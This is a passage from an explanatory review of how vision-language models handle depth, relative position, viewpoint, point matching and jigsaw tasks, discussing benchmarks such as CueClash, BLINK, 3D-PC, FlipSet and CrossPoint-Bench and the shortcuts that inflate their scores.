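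Min and colleagues found the same weakness in existing benchmarks. On EmbSpatial-Bench, Qwen3-VL-235B answered 73.3% of the questions correctly when the farther object was higher in the image, but only 41.7% when it was lower. On CV-Bench, the corresponding figures were 98.1% and 90.8%. A model can therefore do very well on a depth benchmark while relying on the shortcut of treating the higher object as farther away, because that shortcut gives the wrong answer on so few of the questions.

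### CueClash

These studies tested the order of two objects. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) extends the idea to questions that depend on layout, such as whether an object would fit through a gap. Its computer-generated scenes contain four to eight cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones on a grey floor. The model gets one picture and one statement about the three-dimensional scene, and answers true or false. Each object has its own colour. Sizes are random, so knowing how large things usually are doesn't help.

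Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that a pink cube was too wide to pass between a purple cylinder and an orange sphere, although it fits. In the picture, the cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap is 60, but on the floor the cube measures 1.12 units and the gap 1.85. The cube is closer to the camera, where one unit covers about 118 pixels. The gap is farther away and at a slant, so one unit of it covers only about 32 pixels. When Dan added a to-scale map of the scene from above, all three models answered that the cube fits.

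CueClash has five relations, and Dan names a simple picture-plane cue for each:

| Relation | When the statement is true | Cue in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Closer | A is nearer the camera than B | A covers more pixels |
| Taller | A is really taller than B | A is taller in pixels |
| Touching | The two surfaces meet | The visible outlines are within 3 pixels of each other |
| Between | On the floor, C is close to the line joining A and B | In the picture, C is close to that line |
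| Fits | The gap on the floor is at least as wide as the object | The gap is at least as wide in pixels as the object |

Each relation has 120 statements at each difficulty level. The cue is right for half of them and wrong for the other half, and each half has 30 true and 30 false statements. A model that only followed the cues would therefore score 50%. Dan defines the shortcut gap as a model's accuracy on the statements where the cue is right minus its accuracy on those where it is wrong. At medium difficulty, GPT-5.5 scored 96.0% on the first group and 61.0% on the second, a gap of 35 points. The table gives the range over the three difficulty levels, at low reasoning effort.

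| Model | Accuracy | Shortcut gap, in points | Gap without "between" and "touching" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84–86% | 18–21 | 7–12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76–79% | 29–37 | 27–29 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 79–82% | 24–25 | 17–22 |

There is no gap for "closer", but this is not good evidence that the models judge depth well. The cue for "closer" is pixel area, but a model could get all 480 statements right by relying on height in the frame. Everything stands on the same floor, so the lower object is always the nearer one. The largest gaps, up to 68 points, are for "fits". High reasoning effort narrows these gaps but does not remove them.

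"Fits" statements can mislead in two ways, and the models handle them differently. If the object looks narrow enough but does not fit, it is farther away than the gap, and a viewer only has to allow for distance. If it looks too wide but does fit, the gap usually runs away from the camera, and the picture squeezes it. Dan wrote a simple program that allows for distance but ignores the squeezing, and compared it with the models on 30 medium-difficulty statements of each type:

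| | Looks narrow enough, does not fit | Looks too wide, fits |
|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 93% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 43% | 57% |

Opus 5.5 mostly accounts for distance and has trouble mainly with gaps that run away from the camera. GPT-5.5 does badly both at accounting for distance and at judging those gaps, as a model would if it compared widths in pixels.

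Statements with misleading cues might be harder for other reasons, such as a third object in the way. Dan adjusted for several of these, including occlusion, clutter and how close each case was to the dividing line between true and false. Most of each "fits" gap remained after the adjustment. At medium difficulty, the gaps fell from 32 to 24 points for Opus 5.5, from 65 to 56 for GPT-5.5 and from 45 to 29 for Gemini.

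The adjustment does not work for "between". The false statements with a misleading cue are also the borderline ones, in which the middle object is only moderately out of line, so the data can't separate the effect of the cue from the effect of being borderline. The models also use the word more loosely than the benchmark does. When they were given the exact floor positions but no definition of "between", they still had gaps of 10 to 28 points, and the gaps vanished with a numerical definition.

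"Touching" is a problem in a different way, because a third object hides the point of contact whenever two objects touch but the cue suggests otherwise. Opus 5.5 got only 10% of these cases right, but the pictures may not show whether the objects touch. Its score on them rose to 83% when Dan told it that the benchmark leaves out near misses, although this gives no information about the geometry of the particular scene. The gaps without these two relations are therefore the fairer measure of how far a model follows the picture plane. Dan did not test people on the pictures, so the size of a person's gap is also unknown.

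### From the picture to the layout

A model could fail these questions because it cannot apply the relations or because it cannot recover the layout from the picture. Dan tested this by giving the models the same medium-difficulty scenes in other forms. Pixel measurements describe the picture in text, listing each object's outline box, its centre, the point where it meets the floor and its visible area. Camera depths give each object's distance along the camera's viewing direction. Ground coordinates describe the floor plan. The table gives the shortcut gap over all five relations, in points.

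| Input | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 21.3 | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Picture and depth map | 13.3 | 30.0 | 21.0 |
| Picture and pixel measurements | 15.0 | 30.7 | 24.3 |
| Picture and camera depths | 18.0 | 15.7 | 18.0 |
| Picture, pixel measurements and camera depths | 15.7 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Picture and map from above | 4.0 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Picture and ground coordinates | 4.7 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
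| Ground coordinates and exact definitions, no picture | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

With the input in the last row, the models got 99% to 100% of the statements right, so they can apply the relations once they have the layout. They have more trouble when the input is pixel measurements and camera depths. A program can answer every "closer" and "between" statement and 97% of the "fits" statements from the same numbers, so this input contains almost everything those relations need. With this input, the models' "fits" gaps fell to 10, 17 and 20 points, but their "between" gaps stayed at 28 to 37. In a separate test that defined "between" exactly and gave the models only the pixels where objects meet the floor, they measured the angles in the picture without converting them to angles on the floor.

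The picture sometimes seems to override the pixel measurements. GPT-5.5 had a "fits" gap of 68 points when given both the picture and the measurements, and 42 points with the measurements alone. For Gemini, removing the picture reduced the gap from 42 points to 18.

Dan also asked each model to map the layout from above, giving the floor position and width of every object from the picture alone. Dan then shifted, rotated and scaled each map to match the true one as closely as possible, and compared the two maps' depth relative to their width. A ratio of 1 means the model's map has the right proportions, and a lower ratio means it squashes depth. For comparison, Dan made a map by copying the objects' positions straight from the picture.

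| Map | Depth-to-width ratio, medium | Depth-to-width ratio, hard |
|---|---|---|
| True layout | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Copied from the picture | 0.61 | 0.30 |

The maps mostly keep the objects in the right depth order, like the floor plan with the three chairs, but GPT-5.5's maps squash depth almost as much as a direct copy of the picture. Dan measures each model's correction with an index, computed from the logarithms of the ratios, that is 0 for the copied map and 1 for the true layout. Opus 5.5 scored about 0.6 at both difficulty levels, while GPT-5.5 scored about 0 at medium difficulty and 0.12 at hard difficulty. By Dan's reading, people who judged the shapes of objects on real ground in an earlier experiment scored about 0.5, so some squashing of depth is normal.

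The models may not use these maps to answer. When Dan compared the maps with the answers on misleading "fits" statements, a wrong map poorly predicted a wrong answer to the same statement. The models may produce the map and the answer separately, relying too heavily on the picture for both.

### Misleading photos

The three models score far higher on photos than on CueClash. On the 600 depth questions in CV-Bench, Opus 5.5 got 98.2% right, Gemini 95.7% and GPT-5.5 95.0%. But in 85.3% of these questions, the nearer object was also lower in the frame. On the other 88, accuracy was roughly 90% for Opus 5.5, 80% for GPT-5.5 and 77% for Gemini, which is 10, 18 and 22 points lower than on the rest. These 88 questions make up 15% of the test but account for 60% to 82% of the mistakes, depending on the model.

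CV-Bench also asks which of two objects is closer to a third. This requires some knowledge of the layout. The object that looked closer in the picture was in fact closer in 80.2% of the 600 questions. In the remaining 119, accuracy was 19 points lower for Opus 5.5, 28 for Gemini and 48 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 chose the object that looked closer in 48% of these cases, about as often as it chose the right one.

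The photo results are an upper limit on the effect of the cues, because Dan did not adjust for how hard the misleading questions were in other respects. A small test with generated scenes suggests that the models do not simply treat lower objects as nearer. Dan put objects on pedestals so that height in the frame was misleading in 16 "closer" statements. Two of the models got all 16 right and the third got 15. These scenes showed what each object was standing on, which is often harder to make out in a crowded photo.

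## Relative position and viewpoint

Questions about relative position call for at least three different judgements, and models do much better at some than at others. The first is position in the flat image, such as whether a cat appears to the left of a sofa. The second is contact between simple shapes, such as whether two circles overlap or two lines cross. The third is position from the viewpoint of someone in the scene, such as whether the sofa is to the left of a woman standing in the room. The first two depend only on the layout of the flat image, but the third also requires the model to work out which way the woman is facing and where things stand on the floor.

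### The camera's left and a person's left

A frame of reference fixes what words such as "left" and "in front" mean. In the camera's frame, left is the left side of the photo. In an object's own frame, the object's front sets the directions, so only things with a front, such as people, cars and chairs, have their own frame. *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition* (Khemlani, Tran and colleagues, 2025) points out that "the car is to the left of the truck" is therefore ambiguous, because "left" can mean left in the picture or a vehicle's own left, which is the driver's side in the United States.

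The two frames can give opposite answers. Suppose a woman faces the camera and a suitcase stands beside her, to the left in the photo. In the camera's frame, the suitcase is left of the woman. But her right hand is on that side, so in her own frame the suitcase is on her right.

The general rule needs three numbers. Let x be how far the suitcase stands from her towards the right of the photo, and z how far it stands beyond her, away from the camera. Let θ be the angle she has turned clockwise, as seen from above, starting with her back to the camera. Then

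distance to her right = x cos θ − z sin θ

distance in front of her = x sin θ + z cos θ

For the suitcase, x is −1 and z is 0.

| The woman faces | θ | Distance to her right | Distance in front of her | The suitcase is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the camera | 0° | −1 | 0 | On her left |
| The right side of the photo | 90° | 0 | −1 | Behind her |
| The camera | 180° | 1 | 0 | On her right |
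| The left side of the photo | 270° | 0 | 1 | In front of her |

The suitcase stays on the left of the photo, so a model that answers from the camera's viewpoint is right only when the woman has her back to the camera. *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models* (2026) reports this pattern in GPT-4o and the open model LLaVA 1.5 13B, which typically fail when the person faces a different direction from the camera.

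### Left and right in the picture

BLINK's spatial relation questions mostly test whether a model can judge position from the camera's viewpoint. For each question, the model judges whether a given relation holds between two named objects in an ordinary photo. On the 143 questions in the test half, GPT-4V scored 72.03% and the best models of 2024 scored 77.62%, against 50% for guessing and 98.25% for people. A guesser would match GPT-4V's score less than once in a million attempts. GPT-4V covered 46% of the distance from chance to human accuracy and the best models 57%. On depth, GPT-4V covered only about a fifth of the equivalent distance.

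One likely reason is that models such as Qwen3-VL receive each patch's position in the image but not its distance from the camera. Naming the objects also lets a model guess from how they are usually arranged.

Progress since then looks modest, at least for small models. In *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026), Kim, Shimose and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models, with reasoning turned off. It scored 81.4% on 113 of BLINK's validation questions, with a standard error of almost four points. That is less than four points above the best score from 2024.

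An average over many questions can also hide answers that change with the wording. Khemlani and colleagues built the TableTest images to check for this. They took 64 everyday objects, such as a blender and a cupcake, and rendered every pair side by side on a table, in both orders. That gave 4,032 images, each with one object clearly to the left of the other. They tested InstructBLIP, Idefics2 and Llama 3.2, three open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. Each model could name at least 96% of the objects shown alone.

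One of their questions has four versions that mean the same thing. In the table, A is the object on the left, and the scores are averages over the three models.

| Question | Position of the right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Is A to the left of, or to the right of, B? | First | 89% |
| Is A to the right of, or to the left of, B? | Second | 66% |
| Is B to the right of, or to the left of, A? | First | 88% |
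| Is B to the left of, or to the right of, A? | Second | 70% |

Swapping "left" and "right" lowered scores by about 20 points. Llama 3.2 scored 98% overall on this question and did well on all four versions, so the other two models account for the drop. Their average must have fallen from roughly 85% to roughly 50%.

The models seem to prefer whichever option comes first. Khemlani and colleagues tested this by adding a third, irrelevant option, "inside of". Putting it first did not lower accuracy, so they rejected this explanation. The test is not conclusive, because a model could easily rule out "inside of" when a cupcake stands beside a blender and still favour the earlier of the two plausible options.

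Negation caused more trouble. When the models had to pick a true statement from four, Llama 3.2 got 86% right and Idefics2 84%. When they had to pick a false one, they got 44% and 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing, since two of the four statements were false. Both scored about 85% on the same negated question when a two-sentence description replaced the image, so they could follow the instruction but had trouble doing so while also reading the answer from a picture.

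These models were small even by 2025 standards, so the result is weak evidence of how much wording affects the best models of 2026. But it shows that testing with a single phrasing can misstate a model's ability by 20 points or more.

### Circles that touch and lines that cross

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known test of contact between shapes. It uses plain drawings on a white background, so there is no depth to recover. Judging "touching", "between" and "fits" in Dan's rendered scenes does require depth, because these relations depend on the layout of the floor.

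In the circle task, the model judges whether two filled circles of equal size overlap or touch. The 768 images vary the circles' size, direction and spacing, from an overlap of a quarter of the diameter to a gap of half the diameter. In the line task, the model counts how often a red and a blue line cross. Each line has one bend, and the lines cross 0, 1 or 2 times. A later version of the paper added two Gemini 2.0 models.

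| Model | Two circles | Crossing lines |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 75.9% | 41.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 86.5% | 43.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.8% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93.6% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.0% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Thinking | 88.2% | 77.5% |

The circle scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that always answered "no" would score at least 62.5%. Ten of the 16 spacings leave a gap between the circles.

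Most of the mistakes came when the circles were close together. GPT-4o was nearly always right when the circles clearly overlapped, but when the gap was 5% of the diameter it was right only 18% of the time, usually reporting contact. Depending on the image, that gap is about 3 to 14 pixels wide, less than half the width of the area that one image token covers in Qwen3-VL. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the opposite tendency, missing about a third of the slightest overlaps but always answering correctly when the gap was at least 15% of the diameter.

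Closeness also explains many of the errors with lines. Claude 3 Sonnet got 19% right when the two lines were closest together and 100% when they were farthest apart. GPT-4o showed no such trend and scored between 29% and 52% at every distance, so its errors must have had some other cause as well.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found the same effect of spacing when models counted overlapping circles arranged like the Olympic logo. As they moved the circles apart, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 66% to 100%. Gemini 1.5 Pro got only 51% right even at the widest spacing, mainly because it tended to answer "five". When it miscounted more than five circles, it answered "five" 99.74% of the time. "Blind" is therefore too strong a word for these models, which did well on clearly separated shapes and badly on small gaps and unfamiliar numbers.

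Newer scores on the line task do not show clear progress. Kim and colleagues measured 73.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning and 66.3% for Claude Sonnet 4, both below the 85.4% for Gemini 2.0 Flash in the table. But the two studies are hard to compare because their set-ups must differ in some way: Kim and colleagues got only 8.2% for GPT-4o, far below both the original 41.6% and chance.

The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% on a related task, tracing lines through intersections in the BabyVision test, while most of the other models scored zero.

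### What someone else in the scene can see

Psychologists divide visual perspective taking into two levels. Level 1 is knowing whether another person can see an object. Level 2 is knowing how the object looks or where it is from that person's position. A 6 on a table, for example, looks like a 9 to someone sitting opposite.

*Beyond Recognition* (Goral, Ziarko and colleagues, 2025) tested relative position and viewpoint with 144 photos of a LEGO figure and one object, such as a dog or a chair. The photos covered every combination of nine figure and object pairs, four object positions and two camera angles, with the figure facing either towards the object or away from it. The models answered in their own words, and research assistants marked the answers, giving part credit for partly correct ones. All five models were good at naming and counting what was in the pictures, but their other results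 were much more uneven.

| Question | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.2 11B | Claude 3 Sonnet | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the top of the image is north, in which direction is the object from the figure? | 98.6% | 89.9% | 83.3% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 34% |
| Which way is the figure facing? | 72.9% | 55.6% | 41.7% | 38.9% | 29.9% | 29% |
| Does the figure see the object? | 87.5% | 56.2% | 48.6% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 50% |
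| Where is the object from the figure's perspective? | 59.0% | 35.1% | 30.2% | 31.9% | 34.0% | 32% |

The models scored high on questions about position in the picture and lower when the answer depended on which way the figure faced. On the last question, four of the five models scored near chance. GPT-4o scored 59.0%, but a model that always answered "front" would have scored 50%. The figure always faced towards the object or away from it, so the accepted answer included "front" in half of the images.

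The mistakes are consistent with models judging position from the camera's viewpoint. Models often said that an object behind the figure was to its left or right. For example, if a woman is facing sideways in the image with a suitcase behind her, a model that ignores which way she is facing would say the suitcase is to her left or right. Claude 3 Sonnet instead lost points because, on 45 of the 144 images, it mostly either objected that a toy cannot see or misidentified the object. This helps explain why it scored below 50% on whether the figure sees the object.

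GPT-4 Turbo strongly tended to answer "east" when asked which way the figure faced. Goral and colleagues removed the objects from 36 of the images, and it answered "east" for 31 of them. With compass letters drawn on the images, it still answered "east" 27 times out of 36. It also gave that answer for all eight photos of a real person.

In principle, whether the figure sees the object follows from two simpler facts, the direction of the object from the figure and the direction the figure faces. Goral and colleagues therefore put the figure's true direction into the prompt. Scores rose only slightly, so besides misjudging that direction, the models also failed to combine the two facts.

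Linsley, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The 3D-PC*, compared Level 1 perspective taking with relative depth on the same images. They built three-dimensional scenes from videos of real objects and added a green camera and a red ball. They asked which of the two was nearer to the viewer (relative depth) and whether the green camera could see the ball (perspective taking). The second question depends on line of sight, since the camera can see the ball only if nothing blocks the straight line between them.

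The study tested 327 neural networks, nearly all of them image networks without a language model. For the image networks, it used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read an answer from a network's internal vectors. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude 3 received written instructions and the same labelled practice images as the human participants.

People scored only 74.7% on depth order, probably because each image was small and stayed on the screen for only three seconds. Fifteen networks scored within the margin of error of people, and three did better. On the line-of-sight question, people scored 86.8%, the best image network 53.8%, ChatGPT and Gemini 52%, and Claude 3 50%. With 94 test images, none of these four network scores differs reliably from guessing.

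Linsley and colleagues then fine-tuned the image networks, training them further on up to 7,480 images from the task. Afterward, 97% of the networks beat people on depth order, and four reached human accuracy on line of sight. Those four may have learned to follow lines of sight, or they may have found a shortcut in the images.

A modified version of the test was designed to tell these apart. The viewer's camera stayed still while the green camera and the ball moved across the scene in small steps, passing behind or in front of an object in the middle. The ball was therefore visible to the green camera at first, then hidden, then visible again. Three people scored 87% on this version, and the best fine-tuned network scored 66%. However, more than 300 networks were tested on only 100 images. If they had all guessed, the best score would have been about 64% or 65%.

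Linsley and colleagues mapped which pixels most affected each answer and found that the more accurate networks relied more on the pixels of the relevant objects, the green camera and the ball. They concluded that the networks used the objects' sizes and positions in the picture instead of the line between them. They did not fine-tune any of the vision-language models, so the experiment does not show whether the same training would teach those models a similar shortcut.

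### Viewpoint results from 2026

More recent work suggests that some models get almost nothing from the image when a question uses a person's frame of reference. When *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a spatial benchmark without the images, the model's score fell by 14.80% on questions in the camera's frame but rose by 1.12% on questions in another frame.

*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports even worse results for Level 2 on a test called FlipSet. Each image shows a card with characters on it, such as "81", and a toy monkey on the far side of the card. The model must choose which of four options shows what the monkey sees. The expected answer is the characters rotated by 180 degrees, here "18". The average score of 103 open models was 8.96%, compared with 25% for guessing. About 76% of all answers, or 83% of the wrong ones,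 matched the camera's view.

However, the answer key does not match the scene the paper describes. It turns "81" by 180 degrees, which is what the monkey would see if the card lay flat on a table between the monkey and the camera. The paper describes an upright card with the print facing the camera and the back facing the monkey, so the monkey would see a blank card, which is not among the options. The very low average is therefore weaker evidence about perspective taking than it seems.

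Wang and colleagues also gave 24 of the models the two parts of the task separately. The models averaged 90.4% on judging whether the monkey's view differs from the camera's, 26.1% on turning the characters alone, and 10.3% on the full task. Some larger models could turn the characters about half the time. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, scored 50.5% on turning alone and 33.9% on the full task. Wang and colleagues take the drop on the full task as evidence that models have both skills but cannot combine them. The faulty key could produce the same drop, because nothing in the scene as described calls for turning the characters. The low average for turning alone is easier to interpret, since it does not depend on where the monkey sits.

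FlipSet did not include the leading closed models, but *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on a benchmark that scores spatial skills separately. GPT-5.4 scored 31.43% on perspective (people scored 91.43%), 42.86% on spatial relationships (people 88.57%) and 76.67% on depth (people 100%). Its score on spatial relationships was far below Gemini 2.5 Flash's on BLINK's relation questions, so the two benchmarks probably test different things under similar names.

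The perspective scores are all consistent with a test of only 35 questions, which would mean GPT-5.4 got 11 right. With so few questions, its underlying accuracy could be anywhere from about 19% to 48%, but even 48% is more than 40 points below the human score. GPT-5.4 is older than OpenAI's GPT-6 models, so the best models of late 2026 may do better.

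## Matching points and fitting pieces

Relative depth and position can usually be judged from one image, but matching needs two. BLINK tests three kinds of match:

- Visual correspondence means finding the same physical point. If someone photographs a wall at noon and again at dusk from farther left, the match for a chip in the paint is the same chip.
- Semantic correspondence means finding the same part on a different object of the same kind. The left ear tip of one cat corresponds to the left ear tip of another.
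- Functional correspondence means finding the point that serves the same purpose in a named action. If a person pounds something with a pot and then with a hammer, the bottom of the pot corresponds to the face of the hammer.

BLINK uses markers because points are hard to identify in words. Even a good description can lead to the wrong match. In one BLINK question, the marked point is on a dark blue square among other coloured squares. GPT-4V described the square and its neighbours in detail, then chose point D, saying that D had the same surroundings. The right answer was C, but GPT-4V had misjudged where the markers were and placed C on a green square.

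### How BLINK builds its matching questions

The visual correspondence questions use HPatches, a dataset of scenes photographed from different viewpoints or in different light. For two photos of a flat surface, nine numbers called a homography give the position (x′, y′) in the second photo of any point (x, y) in the first:

x′ = (h₁x + h₂y + h₃) / (h₇x + h₈y + h₉)

y′ = (h₄x + h₅y + h₆) / (h₇x + h₈y + h₉)

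HPatches supplies these numbers, so the right answers come from geometry, not human judgement. Fu and colleagues chose three other distinctive points at random as the wrong options.

The semantic correspondence questions use SPair-71k, which has pairs of photos with labelled object parts. The wrong options are other labelled parts, so if the correct answer is a cat's nose, the wrong options might be its ears and paws. The functional correspondence questions use similar pairs from FunKPoint, and each question names the action.

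The camera-motion task, which BLINK calls multi-view reasoning, also depends on matching. The model gets two frames from a video shot by a camera circling an object and has to judge whether the camera moved left or right. Fu and colleagues offered only these two answers because even people may struggle to describe a three-dimensional movement precisely.

| Task | GPT-4V | Gemini Pro | Claude 3 Opus | People | Guessing |
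|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual correspondence | 37.21% | 37.21% | 31.40% | 99.42% | 25% |
| Semantic correspondence | 30.00% | 22.14% | 20.71% | 96.07% | 25% |
| Functional correspondence | 31.54% | 32.31% | 22.31% | 80.77% | 25% |
| Camera motion | 58.65% | 41.35% | 57.89% | 92.48% | 50% |

GPT-4V's visual correspondence score is too high to be luck, but its semantic and functional scores are not clearly better than guessing.

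DIFT, a specialized method that compares points using the internal vectors of an image generator, did far better than GPT-4V. It takes the vector at the marked point and picks whichever of the four candidates has the most similar vector. On the validation half, it answered 96.51% of the visual correspondence questions correctly, against 33.72% for GPT-4V. On semantic correspondence, it got 71.22%, against 28.78% for GPT-4V and 94.60% for people. Like Depth Anything in the depth test, DIFT works from the coordinates of the points, so it does not have to find the circles.

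On camera motion, a specialist called LoFTR, which matches points between two images, scored 90.22%. GPT-4V scored 55.64% on the same questions.

### A shortcut in the visual correspondence questions

In *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues*, Janjua, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the validation half. The table also includes the specialist and human scores that Fu and colleagues measured on the same half.

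| Task | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-4B | Specialist | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual correspondence | 76.74% | 91.86% | 86.62% | 96.51% | 99.56% |
| Semantic correspondence | 53.24% | 64.03% | 61.87% | 71.22% | 94.60% |
| Camera motion | 41.35% | 48.12% | 45.90% | 90.22% | 92.10% |

Most visual correspondence questions can be answered without looking at the images. Janjua and colleagues wrote a program that takes the coordinates of the marked point in the first image and picks the candidate with the nearest coordinates in the second. It scored 85%, so the models' high scores are weak evidence that visual correspondence is nearly solved.

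The program works because the camera barely moves between most of the photos. Most points shift by less than 5% of the image's diagonal, or about 72 pixels in a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel photo, while the wrong options are scattered at random. GPT-5 Mini scored lower than the program, Qwen3-VL-4B scored about the same, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 7 percentage points higher. Only Gemini's score is good evidence that a model compared what the points look like, and only for the 7 percentage points above the program's score. GPT-4V's 33.72% is worse than it seemed in 2024, because roughly locating the circles would have been enough for a much higher score.

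Another experiment suggests that GPT-5 Mini relies on position. Janjua and colleagues gave it image pairs with lines drawn between matching points and had it fill in the missing coordinates for the second image. Its errors grew with the distance each point had moved, because it often copied the coordinates from the first image. When the model answered BLINK questions using the coordinates it had filled in, it did worse than the program.

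Semantic correspondence is a better test of matching because the two photos show different objects in different poses. Scores on it have roughly doubled since GPT-4V but are still at least about 30 points below human scores.

Performance on camera motion has hardly improved. All three models scored below 50%, and GPT-5 Mini answered 55 of 133 questions correctly, which is low enough that it may be making a systematic error, such as mixing up the labels "left" and "clockwise".

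Functional correspondence gets less attention, and Janjua and colleagues left it out. *The Cost of Language* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 17.7% on this task, below the 25% expected from guessing. The same model scored 32.6% on visual and 32.4% on semantic correspondence.

### Matching points when the camera moves

*Towards Cross-View Point Correspondence in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder test, CrossPoint-Bench, built from videos of real rooms. It has 1,000 questions about places a person or robot might touch, such as a light switch or the handle of a teacup. In one task, the model chooses the matching point from several candidates in another view. In a second, it gives the coordinates itself, and its answer is correct if it falls within the target's outline. In a third, the model sees a single image and points to a target described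 in words.

| Model | Choose the match | Point to the match | Point to a described target in one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.46% | 5.18% | 11.80% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 63.46% | 10.15% | 8.70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.26% | 16.41% | 32.92% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 62.18% | 6.48% | 60.25% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning version | 66.03% | 39.31% | 65.22% |
| People | 97.44% | 93.63% | 79.51% |

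Gemini 2.5 Pro scores more than 30 points lower on choosing the match than on BLINK's visual correspondence questions. The two tests differ in other ways, but one would expect this gap if small camera movements make BLINK easy.

The low pointing scores have more than one cause. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 could rarely point to a described target even within one image, so their scores on the two-view task are weak evidence of how well they match points. Without reasoning, Qwen3-VL-235B found 60.25% of the described targets but only 6.48% of the matching points, so it can give usable coordinates but has trouble finding the same point in the other view. Copying the coordinates from the first image, as GPT-5 Mini did, could cause such a drop.

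Models also do poorly at matching whole objects. In *Are They the Same?* (2025), an object-matching benchmark built from 15 datasets and internet videos, GPT-4o scored 42.65%.

### When the point has a name

If words are usually a poor way to identify a point, models that work largely in words should do better on points that have names. *SOCO* (Dünkel, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with semantic correspondence in 100 categories of animals, vehicles, furniture and hand-held objects. Each labelled point has a description such as "center point of the front left wheel of a bus".

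The model got a target photo with four marked candidates. In one version of the question, a marker in another photo showed which part to find. In another, the model got only a description of the part. In both versions, the model answered each question four times with the options in different orders, and it had to be right every time to score. A model that guessed afresh each time would score (1/4)⁴, or about 0.4%, while one that guessed a point once and stuck to it would score 25%.

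All seven vision-language models did better with the description than with the marker. The best of them got 34.2% with the marker, 54.0% with the description and 30.8% with both. DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, got 81.0% by comparing its vectors at the marked points.

The description makes the task easier because the model no longer has to look at two photos. But the difference is large enough to suggest that models can often find a front left wheel when told to, and are much worse at recognising from a circle that they should look for the front left wheel.

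Semantic correspondence requires recognising a kind of part and choosing the right copy of it. Dünkel and colleagues measured these skills separately for DINOv2. The model put 78.9% of points on the right kind of part, such as a wheel centre, but only 60.4% on the right copy, such as the front left wheel rather than the rear right one. Chairs and tables were hardest, probably because their legs look alike. Wrong answers to BLINK's semantic questions include both kinds of error.

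### Newer models

Some evidence suggests that newer models combine views much better. *MultiView-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can merge several views into one consistent layout. On a task with three views of a grid, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 24.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.3%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.3%. But on versions with rotations of 23 to 90 degrees, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 37.7% and 60.7%. These tasks do not involve matching a marked point, so they are indirect evidence about correspondence.

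*MarrBench* (2026) tests models released in the autumn of 2026 on 54 classic vision tasks, such as outlining the parts of a page and finding defects on a circuit board. Gemini 4 Argon leads with 65.2 points out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 60.2. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 73.8 on generated images but only 40.8 on real ones, so good results on clean generated grids may not carry over to matching points in photos.

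### BLINK's jigsaw questions

Jigsaw tasks also involve matching, but between the edges of pieces. BLINK cuts a photo into a three-by-three grid and keeps the top left, top middle and middle left pieces, which leaves a gap where the centre piece belongs. The model chooses between the centre piece and another piece picked at random from the same photo. The correct piece continues the picture across its top and left edges.

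People answered 99.00% of the 150 test questions correctly and GPT-4V answered 62.67% correctly, where guessing would get 50%. On the validation half, Janjua and colleagues measured 76.00% for GPT-5 Mini, 78.00% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80.00% for InternVL3.5-4B, a small open model.

Several of the 2024 scores are too strange to be measures of skill:

| Score | Right answers out of 150 | Models |
|---|---|---|
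| 54.00% | 81 | Gemini Pro and five open models |
| 46.00% | 69 | OpenFlamingo |
| 34.67% | 52 | LLaVA-internLM2-7B |
| 32.67% | 49 | Claude 3 Opus |
| 26.00% | 39 | MiniGPT-4-v2 |
| 11.33% | 17 | LLaVA-v1.5-7B |
| 3.33% | 5 | Qwen-VL-Max |

The top two rows add up to exactly 150, so six models probably gave one letter every time and OpenFlamingo gave the other.

The other scores are too low to come from guessing on all 150 questions. A model that did so would score as low as Qwen-VL-Max only about 4 times in 10³⁷ attempts. The most plausible cause is unusable replies. A model that makes n valid guesses gets n/2 right on average, so Qwen-VL-Max's five right answers would fit 10 valid guesses and 140 unusable replies, and LLaVA-v1.5-7B's 17 would fit 34 valid guesses and 116 unusable replies.

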